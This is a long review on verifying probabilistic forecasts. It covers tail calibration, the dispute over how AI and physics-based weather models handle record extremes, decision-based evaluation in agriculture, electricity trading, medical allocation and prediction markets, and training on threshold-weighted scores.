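### How can forecasters check calibration in the tail?

Allen and colleagues propose checking two things as the threshold t rises towards the highest possible outcome. One is occurrence, which is how often outcomes exceed t. The occurrence ratio divides the observed number of exceedances by the number the forecasts predicted on average, and it should approach 1. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts predict too few extremes.

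Severity concerns how far outcomes exceed t once they do. For each outcome y above t, the forecaster calculates

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

which is the forecast probability, given an exceedance, of a value no higher than y. These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, if a forecast gives winds above 20 m/s a chance of 20% and winds above 24 m/s a chance of 5%, an observed wind of 24 m/s has a z of 0.75. Tail calibration requires both the right occurrence and the right severity.

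A forecast can correctly predict the size of extremes but not how often they occur, or the reverse. If it doubles the true probability of exceeding every level above some threshold, it predicts extremes twice as often as they occur but still gives the right distribution of their size. A forecaster can also issue a realistic mix of calm and stormy forecasts but assign them to the wrong days. The average number of extremes is then right, but their sizes don't match the forecasts.

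Good overall calibration does not guarantee tail calibration. The standard check calculates F(y), the forecast probability of a value at or below the outcome, and looks for an even spread between 0 and 1. One of Allen and colleagues' examples passes this check perfectly and fails in the tail. Suppose a river's level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 metre above a mark. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin:

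- On heads, the forecaster spreads half the probability over the correct range and half over the metre below it. F(y) is then always between 0.5 and 1.
- On tails, the other half goes over the metre above instead, and F(y) is between 0 and 0.5.

The two kinds of day together give a perfectly even spread, so intervals such as the central 90% range contain the right share of outcomes. But the river exceeds 0.99 metres on only 1% of days, while the average forecast probability of this is 25.5%, so the occurrence ratio is 0.04.

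Allen and colleagues prove that a forecast is tail calibrated if it meets a stricter kind of calibration, in which outcomes follow each issued distribution on the occasions when the forecaster issues it. This stricter condition is difficult to check in practice. Like overall calibration, tail calibration does not reward sharpness, so a climatological forecaster passes the test. The test can therefore supplement proper scores but not replace them. Its threshold must be high enough to represent extremes but low enough to leave sufficient cases.

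### Do AI weather models underestimate records?

These questions of evaluation were central to a 2026 dispute over forecasts of record-breaking weather. *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), summarises and disputes *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. Each gives a single forecast instead of an ensemble. The test used local heat, cold and wind records from 1979 to 2017 in the ERA5 reanalysis.

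The AI models underestimated how often later weather broke these records and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural difficulty predicting weather outside the range of their training data.

The main objection is that these AI models are trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of those outcomes. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, when the outcome is y, the perfect forecaster's mean is y/3 on average, which is too low by 1 when the outcome is 1.5 and by 2 when it is 3. Errors would therefore grow with the size of the record even if the model extrapolated well.

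HRES is a single simulation of one possible future, so it can reach extreme values more easily than the mean of many simulations. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that when temperatures broke a heat record, HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases. They argue that comparing HRES with a mean forecast confuses the type of forecast with its quality. This is a good reply to the claim about extrapolation, but it doesn't help a user who compares the AI model's single number directly with a danger level, because that number will still be too low on many dangerous days.

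A muted forecast may still contain the information needed for a good probability. If record heat often follows forecasts of 36°C, a user can learn to treat 36°C as a warning. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured this information in forecasts for 2020. They converted each model's single forecasts into the predictive distributions with the lowest CRPS, requiring a higher forecast to give a higher distribution. They then calculated the twCRPS beyond monthly records. GraphCast did better than HRES for every record type, lead time and variable, including rain, wind, pressure and temperature.

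That result describes potential skill, because the conversion used the same data as the evaluation. In a smaller test of Pangu-Weather and HRES on new data, the ranking largely held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds. Biegert and colleagues also report a separate comparison on records from 2022, in which all the models started from the same analyses and were scored against those analyses. HRES did best at short lead times on the twCRPS but no longer beat the AI models consistently. The advantage of the AI models therefore depends on the test, even after recalibration.

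### What happened with probabilistic AI models?

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem of mean forecasts by comparing ensembles. They tested WeatherNext 2, the operational version of FGN, which is trained on the CRPS; WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast; and ECMWF's physical ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction. The forecasts covered temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. A record was a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Brier skill is the percentage improvement in Brier score over the raw ECMWF ensemble.

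| Ensemble | Brier skill on records, three days ahead | Occurrence ratio, three days ahead | Records above every member, all lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| ECMWF, raw | 0% | 1.48 | 39–45% |

There were 48% more records than the raw ECMWF ensemble predicted, while WeatherNext 2 predicted almost the right number. Both AI models also forecast the severity of extremes well. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was above every member of the raw ECMWF ensemble, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier. The AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

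The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed as few records as the AI models did, but it predicted far too many records. Counting only misses leaves out these false alarms, as it would for the extremist forecaster.

WeatherNext 2's calibration matters because its training score, the CRPS, gives so little weight to rare events. Training on the CRPS evidently did not prevent good forecasts of heat records, perhaps partly because these records are not very far into the tail of the distribution. Thirty-nine years contain about 1,200 days in any one calendar month, so in an unchanging climate a new day would have roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of breaking the record for its month and hour. Warming raises that chance. A record in one place may also be ordinary weather in another, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, so a global model may have learnt from similar conditions elsewhere.

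### How far do the results extend?

The evidence from Wessel and colleagues is strongest for the case they tested, temperature over land in a single year. Temperature varies smoothly and provides many cases, unlike tropical cyclones or extreme rain. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's 2022 ensemble, whose resolution has since increased. They say their results do not rule out difficulties in extrapolating beyond the training data.

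The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. The main results compare forecasts with HRES analyses, which are ECMWF's estimates of the weather at the start of each high-resolution forecast. These analyses contain 795,818 heat records for 2022, and ERA5 contains 622,799. Only 317,268 records appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the AI models had better Brier scores than the ECMWF ensemble for records at noon Greenwich time but worse ones at midnight. An earlier version of GenCast, trained on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat the ECMWF ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst when scored against the HRES analyses. AI models seem to learn the peculiarities of their training data.

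Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both analyses use their measurements. Across 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at a lead time of 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But half of the station records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted, compared with 62–63% for the raw ECMWF ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind, using forecasts for 2022 on a coarser grid. They tested WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast called GenCast-mini, and two other AI ensembles, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. When scored against ERA5, all four had a better twCRPS than the ECMWF ensemble for values beyond the record. Their advantage two days ahead was 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold, but it shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold at ten days.

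Not all of these improvements reflect better forecasts of the records that occurred. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from cases where no record was set and the model gave a record less probability. Avoiding false alarms saves users money, but it does not help them prepare for an event that occurs. For cold far beyond the record, however, all four AI models did better on the actual events.

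The AI models' advantage grew to 55–62% for heat more than two standard deviations above the record, where the standard deviation measures how much the monthly maximum varies from year to year. This result needs particular caution because only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded that level, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The ECMWF ensemble also predicted such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so much of the AI models' advantage came from the ensemble's poor forecasts. Some of that overprediction may reflect a mismatch between the ensemble's climate and the ERA5 records.

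Wind is the clearest example of a general score missing how well models forecast extremes. Two days ahead, the overall CRPS of ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast was 19% worse than that of the ECMWF ensemble, yet their twCRPS beyond the record was 19% and 16% better. WeatherNext 2 was also 16% better beyond the record, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. The advantage often disappeared at longer lead times and further beyond the record. At ten days and two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 predicted extreme wind 5.3 times as often as it occurred, and its Brier score was 21% worse than the ECMWF ensemble's.

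The results for single forecasts are similar. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts from the models that Zhang and colleagues had tested. The ranking for temperature reversed when they changed the dataset used to measure errors, but for observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors whichever dataset they used. This test counts only cases in which a record was broken, so it favours forecasts that predict strong winds more often. Still, it suggests that the problem with wind is harder to attribute to the choice of dataset.

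Loveday and Hertneky compared rainfall forecasts from GraphCast and HRRR, an American physical model with a 3 km grid, against station measurements from January 2022 to August 2024. They turned each single forecast into a distribution by treating the values at nearby grid points as equally likely. Over areas of similar size, HRRR had the better CRPS at every lead time up to 48 hours, but above the 99th percentile of rainfall it was better only at short lead times. GraphCast still predicted heavy rain much less often than the stations recorded it, and averaging HRRR over a similar area explained only part of the difference.

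## Do better scores mean better decisions in practice?

A model can do well on a general score and badly at high thresholds, or the reverse. Researchers have tested whether such differences matter to users by calculating what someone acting on already scored forecasts would have paid or earned.

Rankings by cost are noisier than rankings by score, because two forecasts differ in cost only when they lead to different actions. If two gale forecasts lead the harbour master to different decisions on ten days of the year, only those ten days affect the difference in cost, while the CRPS uses all 365. The two rankings can therefore disagree by chance.

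### Frost, heat and wind power

*Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares ECMWF's physical ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, one of the AI ensembles from the comparison of weather records, using 50-member forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig could not find a weather-dependent decision already expressed as a cost function, so they wrote their own cost functions for three tasks.

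In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect a crop that dies at a temperature θ and is safe at θ + 3°C. Let d be the damage to an unprotected crop, which is 1 at or below θ, 0 at or above θ + 3°C, and falls in a straight line between them. The costs are

without protection: 10c × d

with protection: 10(1 − c) × (1 − d),

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how serious a missed frost is compared with unnecessary protection. The Bayes act is to protect when the forecast average of d exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.7, that is 30%. The heat task is the mirror image, with the highest cost at and above a critical temperature.

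In the wind task, an offshore operator promises between 10% and 100% of capacity, in steps of 10%, or shuts the turbines down at a small fixed cost. Larger promises earn more, but the operator pays a penalty for any shortfall. A surplus carries no penalty, because the farm can reduce its output.

Raeth and Ludwig looked at the costs users incurred and at decision calibration, an idea that researchers had previously applied mainly to medical decisions. A forecast is decision calibrated for a task if the cost it predicts for its own Bayes act matches the cost the user incurs on average. The cost gap measures the mismatch:

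cost gap = |predicted cost − incurred cost|.

When the harbour master's forecast puts the chance of a gale at 10%, the port stays open, at a predicted cost of 0.1 × €200,000 = €20,000 a day. If gales come on 14% of those days, the incurred cost averages €28,000 a day and the cost gap is €8,000.

Decisions can still be poor when the cost gap is small. If gales come on 10% of days, a forecaster who forecasts a 10% chance of a gale every day has no cost gap, but the port never closes and loses €20,000 a day on average, compared with €3,000 with perfect foresight.

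Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap separately for every forecast before averaging, so that overestimates could not cancel underestimates. But this case-by-case gap can favour overconfident forecasts, just as the absolute error of a probability does. When the true chance of a gale is 10%, a forecast of 10% misses the actual cost by €20,000 on nine days in ten and by €180,000 on the tenth, an average of €36,000. A forecast of zero misses only on gale days, so its average gap is €20,000. The incurred cost is a proper score and a safer basis for comparing models.

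For frost, the two models had similar CRPS for temperature, though ArchesWeatherGen was slightly worse seven and ten days ahead. Their cost gaps differed more. ArchesWeatherGen had the smaller gap for plants that die only at low temperatures, but its advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, as θ rose. Raising c had a similar effect because it makes the farmer protect the plants at higher temperatures. Incurred costs generally followed the same trend.

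For heat, the two models again had similar CRPS, but ArchesWeatherGen improved relative to the ECMWF ensemble as the critical temperature rose, especially around the Mediterranean. The pattern was weaker for incurred costs. At 36°C, both models led to the same decision not to protect in many places in central Europe, so those places did not help distinguish them.

In the wind power task, the ECMWF ensemble had the better CRPS for wind speed one day ahead, when most operators sell their power, but ArchesWeatherGen led to slightly lower incurred costs. At some lead times, the models also ranked in opposite orders by cost gap and by incurred cost. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that decision rankings stay closer to CRPS rankings in this task because the operator's choice depends on the whole range of wind speeds.

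The reversal for wind is too small to trust on one year of data without significance tests. Raeth and Ludwig also evaluated the two models against different datasets, the ECMWF ensemble against ECMWF's own analyses and ArchesWeatherGen against ERA5. In the comparisons of record heat, switching between such datasets changed the ranking. The trend across temperature thresholds is more convincing than any single comparison because it appears in two tasks and in both measures. It suggests that models with similar CRPS can differ in ways that matter to particular users, but it does not establish which model a given farmer should use.

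### When will the rains start?

Many Indian farmers depend on a single rainy season of about four months. If they sow after early showers and the continuous rains come much later, the crop may fail. Most public forecasts give the date when the monsoon reaches Kerala, at the country's southern tip, but that date correlates only weakly with when it arrives elsewhere.

In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) therefore tested forecasts of local monsoon onset. They defined it as the first day of the first five-day wet spell after 2 June with at least as much rain as a typical wet spell at that place. That date is the median date of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, and using it as a cut-off removes about 74% of false starts.

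The researchers tested six AI models: GraphCast, GenCast, FuXi, its longer-range counterpart FuXi-S2S, ECMWF's single-forecast AIFS, and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network. They also tested ECMWF's physical model for comparison. The forecasts started twice a week from early May, whether or not the rains were near, so false alarms counted against the models. The researchers checked the forecasts against rain gauge data averaged over areas about 400 km wide, and compared the models with a simple baseline, the average historical onset date.

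Developers had trained these models to minimise errors over the whole globe, mostly a few hours to a few days ahead, and not to predict onset. Even so, most of the models gave useful forecasts of onset in central India up to 15 days ahead, with errors about two days smaller than the baseline's in 2019–2024.

At 16 to 30 days ahead, most models predicted local onset no better than the baseline, but most still beat it when Masiwal and colleagues defined onset by continental-scale winds instead of local rain. Someone who judged the models by those winds would have overestimated how far ahead they could help a farmer.

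The study does not compare the models' global scores with their onset results, so it cannot show how well one ranking predicts the other. But the onset test revealed faults that matter for planting. FuXi had competitive average errors, but in some summers it never predicted an onset. GraphCast's longer-range forecasts had larger errors and more false alarms than the baseline in every test period.

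Six years with one onset each are too few to rank models reliably, so the researchers also ran the publicly available AI models on 1965–1978, before their training data began. No model was best on every measure and in every region. They chose AIFS and NeuralGCM for the 2025 season partly for practical reasons. GenCast had also done well, but it needed about 100 times as much computing time.

The 2025 monsoon was a hard test, because it reached southern India early and then stalled for more than two weeks. These are the results for central India, before any correction of the models:

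| | Historical date | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1–15 days ahead | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False alarm rate, 1–15 days ahead | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Miss rate, 1–15 days ahead | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| Average error, 16–30 days ahead | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarm rate, 16–30 days ahead | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Miss rate, 16–30 days ahead | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

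The historical date is an easy baseline to beat, however, because farmers can see whether the rains have started. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline that updates the historical distribution of onset dates as the season passes without rain. In one area where the monsoon has not arrived by 26 June, the fixed distribution gives a 9% chance of onset in the next week, while the updated one gives 42%. Compared with the updated baseline, the AI models' own forecasts were not good enough to send to farmers more than a week ahead.

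Aitken and colleagues therefore used a regression to combine the updated probabilities with rainfall forecasts from AIFS and NeuralGCM. The regression can weight each source differently for each week ahead. They tested the blend on 2000–2024, predicting each year with a regression fitted to the other years. It improved the Brier score by about 15% over the updated baseline one week ahead and was still better four weeks ahead. Some of those years overlap with the AI models' training data. In 1965–1978, the gains were smaller and lasted three weeks.

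In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent the blended forecasts to about 38 million farmers by text message. The messages gave probabilities because the right response depends on facts the forecaster doesn't know, such as whether a farmer has irrigation or another income. For the same reason, the researchers scored the probabilities of onset in each week rather than scoring the forecasts by one farmer's costs.

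These results measure how well the forecasts predict onset, not how they affect harvests or incomes. Aitken and colleagues argue that even measuring one season's profits could not establish the forecasts' value. For example, a farmer might sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield, and earn less in a year without drought.

### When should a battery charge?

A battery owner can buy electricity in a cheap hour and sell it in an expensive one. In the day-ahead market, the owner must choose both hours before knowing the prices. The choice depends only on which hours are cheap and which are expensive, so an owner whose forecast is €10 too high in every hour will still pick the right hours, despite the forecast's large error.

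*Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) illustrates this with two forecasts for the same day. Both have a root mean squared error of 10 and a mean absolute error of 9, but one earns the battery €24.68 and the other €0.16. The more profitable forecast misses the cheapest and most expensive hours by more, but prices in the hours it picks are almost as good.

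They then made 192 forecasts of German prices, using three types of model with different settings, and calculated the profits from 2020 to 2024 for two batteries. One can charge fully in an hour and the other needs three. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the forecasts matched their ranking by profit, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Measure of forecast quality | One-hour battery | Three-hour battery |
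|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Variability of errors within the day | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Correlation with the day's actual price pattern | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Price difference from choosing the wrong hours | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The last measure is nearly the profit itself, so its success is unsurprising. The correlation with the daily pattern is more informative because it is calculated without the battery's trades. But it also became less reliable for the one-hour battery, falling to 0.26 in the final year of data.

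The 192 forecasts share methods and trading days, so they amount to far fewer than 192 independent tests. Still, the weak link between error and profit has a clear cause and appears within all three types of model. The neural networks had the smallest errors but earned no more than the other models, and sometimes less. In 2024, the one-hour battery's average daily profit ranged from €83 to €103 per megawatt-hour depending on the forecast, compared with €109 for perfect foresight.

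General accuracy was a better guide to economic results in some electricity markets than in others. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) tests the ARHNN method, which had the smallest squared error in nearly every year and market but not the best economic results. On the European exchange EPEX, accuracy and economic performance were not correlated. The link was clearer in the Iberian and New England markets, where only the most accurate methods improved on the benchmark's economic results.

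All these are single-number forecasts, and squared and absolute error measure only their accuracy hour by hour. A proper score for whole distributions did somewhat better in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024). Each day, a simulated trader picked whichever of nine probabilistic models had done best on a given measure over the previous 30 days. One measure was the pinball loss, which scores quantile forecasts, averaged over all hours and 99 quantiles. This average is roughly half the CRPS. Choosing models by it led to higher profits than choosing them by the pinball loss of only the quantiles the trader used, perhaps because 30 days of trades give too little data. Choosing them by how often actual prices fell within the trader's limits worked even better.

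That last result needs caution because the trading rule can reward bad forecasts. The trader sets the highest acceptable buying price at a high quantile of the forecast and the lowest acceptable selling price at a low one. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) shows that exaggerating the forecast's uncertainty can increase profits from such rules.

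Suppose prices in the cheap and expensive hours are independent and normal, with means of €20 and €60 and a standard deviation of €10 each. The trader will pay up to the forecast's 90% quantile in the cheap hour and accept no less than its 10% quantile in the expensive hour, and both orders go through or neither does. Ignoring energy losses, a trader using the true forecast earns an average of €35.6 per megawatt-hour, because the limits block 19% of trades, most of which would have been profitable. If the forecast's spread is doubled, the limits block only about 1% of trades and the average rises to €39.9.

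A user's cost is a proper score only if the user takes the Bayes act, and this trader does not. Hirsch and Ziel also studied batteries that optimise their trades using a full joint forecast. Even then, profit may not distinguish forecasts well, because many forecasts lead to the same trades. A ranking by profit is therefore no more reliable than a ranking by score unless the trading rule is sound and there are enough days to compare.

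### Who should get scarce medical supplies?

In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) examined Covid-19 forecasts for a hypothetical official who must divide 15,000 units of a medical resource among the US states and Washington DC. Each hospital admission needs one unit, and the official aims to minimize unmet need.

The Bayes act gives every state the same forecast probability of having enough. If one state were more likely than another to run short, moving a unit to it from the other would reduce the expected unmet need. Each state therefore receives the same quantile of its own forecast, at the level that makes the allocations add up to 15,000. The allocation score is the unmet need that someone who knew the admissions in advance could have avoided.

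Suppose two places have exponential forecasts of need with means of 1 and 4, and the official has 10 units to allocate. The best allocation is 2 and 8. If the places turn out to need 1 and 10, the second is short by 2. One unit of that shortage was unavoidable because total need exceeded supply by 1, so the score is 1. Doubling both forecast means would change neither the allocation nor the score, because the allocation depends only on the ratio of the means.

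The usual measure of Covid-19 forecasts, the weighted interval score, approximates the CRPS at each location and does depend on the absolute numbers. Gerding and colleagues compared the two scores during the Omicron wave, using forecasts made two weeks ahead. These are some of the results, with lower scores better throughout:

| Forecaster | Allocation score, 3 January 2022 | Interval score, 3 January 2022 | Allocation score, 13 weeks | Interval score, 13 weeks |
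|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| Allocation by population | 865 | none | 464 | none |

On 3 January, near the peak of the wave, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score of ten forecasters but the third-worst allocation score. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but they captured the states' relative needs better and led to the best allocation.

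Much of this disagreement disappeared over a longer period. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.33 among the ten forecasters that week, but about 0.83 among the nine who submitted forecasts for all 13 weeks. Over the 13 weeks, the same four forecasters ranked in the top four on both scores, and USC-SI_kJalpha, which had the best interval score on 3 January, ranked last on both. An agency that chose a forecaster by its long-run interval score would have avoided the worst allocations.

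JHUAPL-SLPHospEns had the best interval score over the 13 weeks, but allocations based on its forecasts left more avoidable need than dividing the supplies by population. Of the nine forecasters, only COVIDhub-ensemble, which combined many teams' forecasts, did better than that simple rule. The interval score could not show this because it does not compare a forecast with what an official could do without one.

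The results come from a single wave and an invented decision. The forecasters submitted only 23 quantiles per state, so Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution before calculating the allocations. The forecasters might have submitted something different if they had known about the allocation score in advance.

### Can accurate forecasters make money by betting?

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as the market's estimate of the event's probability. Researchers can use these markets to compare language models by both their Brier scores and their betting returns.

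In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.18 to 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The leading commercial models scored about as well as the market. Their betting returns had wide confidence intervals, because a few bets on unlikely events can dominate the total. Since the scores were so close and the returns so variable, a difference between ranking models by score and ranking them by return may be mostly noise.

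Accurate forecasters can also lose money more systematically, by choosing their bets poorly. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) reports that every AI agent on a leaderboard that converted forecasts into trades lost money, although several had better proper scores than the market. Fees and limited liquidity may explain part of these losses, but a poor choice of bets can cause losses even without them.

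Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents. One event has a true chance of 90%, which the forecaster gets exactly right. The other nine each have a true chance of 45%, and the forecaster says 51%. The forecaster's total excess Brier score is 0.03, compared with 0.18 for the market. But on average, buying all ten contracts gains 40 cents on the first event and loses 5 cents on each of the others, for a net loss of 5 cents.

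Bets of the right size avoid this problem. Let p be the forecast, q the market price and t the true probability. If the forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts, or sells when this is negative, and the trade does not move the price, the expected profit is

2(p − q)(t − q) = [(q − t)² − (p − t)²] + (p − q)².

The term in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score, and the last term is never negative. A forecaster with a better expected score than the market therefore makes an expected profit. In the example, the forecaster makes a profit of 31 cents under this rule instead of a loss of 5 cents, because the forecaster bets far more on the first event.

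The last term also explains how a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can make money. If the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the forecast is 90%, the market is more accurate. But the forecaster buys an underpriced contract, and the rule gives an expected profit of 8 cents. Profit alone therefore does not prove that a forecaster is more accurate than the market.

Gu and colleagues prove that every proper score has a betting rule of this kind, and that essentially no other rule guarantees a profit whenever the forecaster has the better score and the market is liquid enough. In tests on thousands of AI forecasts, only these rules reliably turned better scores into profit. A month of real-money trading on the exchange Kalshi, which employs one of the researchers, produced encouraging returns, but a month is too short to rule out luck.

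Brier scores and profits agreed more closely in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of the 2024 US elections that compared prediction markets, bookmakers and statistical models based on polls. In the national presidential race and the battleground states, the markets ranked first on both measures, the bookmakers second and the poll-based models last. A simulated trader using any of the poll-based models to bet against Kalshi would not have made money in any group of presidential contests. In the Senate races, the models and the market mostly agreed, so the trader bet little and returns were close to zero.

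## Does weighting the score towards important thresholds help?

Two models with similar CRPS can perform differently at the thresholds where a farmer or a harbour master acts. Modellers who know these thresholds can weight them more heavily in the training loss. In tests so far, this has slightly improved forecasts at those thresholds but usually made them somewhat worse elsewhere. The wrong kind of weighting also produces false alarms.

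### Weighting the observed outcomes

An obvious approach is to give more weight to training cases with extreme outcomes. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, using 48-hour wind forecasts for 124 UK weather stations. Post-processing means statistically correcting a forecast after the weather model has produced it. Their statistical model takes the Met Office's 18-member ensemble and issues a normal distribution cut off at zero. The centre depends on the ensemble's mean, the width on its spread, and both vary with the season. They trained the model on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested it on the next 15 months.

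The loss was w(y) × CRPS(F, y), with the weight

w(y) = min(1, e^((y − a)/b)),

where a is the 90th percentile of the observed wind and b is its standard deviation. A day at or above the 90th percentile counts fully, and a day one standard deviation below it counts 37% as much. Other researchers had proposed this weight for single-number rainfall forecasts.

The new model predicted extreme winds much too often, so its Brier score for wind above the 90th percentile was 18% worse over all test days than that of a model trained on the ordinary CRPS. It looked far better when scored only on days with wind above that level, with a 26% lower CRPS and an 86% lower root mean squared error.

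Such a loss rewards a forecast for exaggerating the probability of the outcomes with the most weight. Suppose the true distribution of tomorrow's wind is normal with a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and that a is 14 and b is 4. The forecast with the lowest expected loss then moves most of the distribution up by 1 m/s and raises the chance of exceeding 14 m/s from 2.3% to 5.5%. Training on more data would bring the model closer to this wrong forecast.

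A modeller can weight outcomes and keep the score proper by weighting the forecast in the same way. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes such scores. If the weight is 1 above a danger level and 0 below it, the score is 0 on every day below the level. On other days, it is the CRPS of the part of the forecast above the level, rescaled to a total probability of 1. For example, if the danger level is 20 m/s, only the 26 m/s member of the earlier five-member wind forecast exceeds it, so the score is 3 if the wind reaches 23 m/s.

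This score does not depend on the forecast probability of a gale, and it is undefined if no ensemble member exceeds the level. Allen therefore recommends it only for events that are not rare or for weights that are positive everywhere. The censored likelihood score, a weighted version of the log score, also evaluates the forecast probability of the event. It equals the ordinary log score on days when the wind exceeds the level, and on other days it is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of staying below the level.

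### Weighting the thresholds

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues also retrained their model on the threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS), a proper score. They set the weight to 1 above the 80th or 90th percentile of each station's wind and 0 below. Training on the twCRPS instead of the ordinary CRPS improved the twCRPS on test data by about 0.8% on average for the 80th percentile and 1.3% for the 90th. The gains were largest at inland stations and smallest on the most exposed coasts, which have the strongest winds. The forecasts also became better calibrated for the size of extreme winds, including on those coasts.

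But the overall CRPS got worse, by 3.6% for the normal model trained above the 90th percentile. Groups of stations with larger gains in the tail also had larger overall losses, and the relationship was nearly linear.

Whether this is a good trade depends on who uses the forecasts. If thresholds above the 90th percentile account for a tenth of the average CRPS, a 1.3% gain there improves the average CRPS by 0.13%, compared with a loss of 3.6%. Users who care about those thresholds would have to count almost 30 times as much as users who care about lower ones for the trade to be worthwhile.

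The researchers trained four models with thresholds at the 60th, 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles, and tested each one at many thresholds. Each did well at and near its own training threshold. The higher that threshold, the worse the model did at ordinary wind speeds, and all four lost skill near the 99th percentile, where there are few observations.

### Why does the rest of the forecast get worse?

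There would be no trade-off with the right model and unlimited data, but this model can adjust only a centre and a width each day. The normal distribution fitted to the shop's demand had the same limitation. The twCRPS treats every wind below the threshold as if it were exactly at the threshold, so training picks the centre and width that best fit strong winds, even if they fit ordinary winds poorly.

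*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, by Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), isolates this effect in a simulation. Outcomes are normally distributed around a known signal, but the modeller can only blend two flawed forecasts. One is similar to the "unfocused" forecaster described earlier, which is well calibrated overall but not in the upper tail. The other is correct above the signal but twice as wide as it should be below it.

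Training on the log score gives the first forecast 72% of the weight, and the resulting blend is not calibrated either overall or in the tail. The researchers then added the censored likelihood score for outcomes above roughly the 95th percentile. Increasing its influence moved the blend towards the second forecast, which has the correct tail but a worse average log score (1.58, compared with 1.52 for the best blend). The added term would not have changed the result if the true distribution had been among the modeller's options.

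Weighting can also matter when the model has the right form but data are limited. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues drew 1,000 outcomes from a blend of a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one, then tried to recover the centre of the normal distribution and a parameter for how heavy the tail is. When both were unknown, the CRPS identified the centre precisely but not the tail parameter, while the twCRPS above the 90th percentile did the reverse. When only the tail parameter was unknown, both scores identified it.

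The researchers also doubt that the theorems about scores and tails, described earlier, matter much in practice, because the errors may lie at levels that nobody will ever observe. Their simulation supports this, but only in a favourable case, with one moderately heavy tail and a model of the right form.

### How much data does it take?

The training period has 641 days, so each station has only about 64 days above its 90th percentile. The researchers therefore put stations with similar winds together in four groups and fitted one model to each group.

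To find out how much pooling was necessary, they trained models on randomly chosen sets of stations and repeated this 50 times. Training on the twCRPS at a single station brought little benefit. Consistent gains required more stations for the 90th percentile than for the 80th, and more still when the training data covered only one year. Neighbouring stations often experience the same storms, so doubling the number of stations adds less than twice the evidence about extremes.

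### Combining the two objectives

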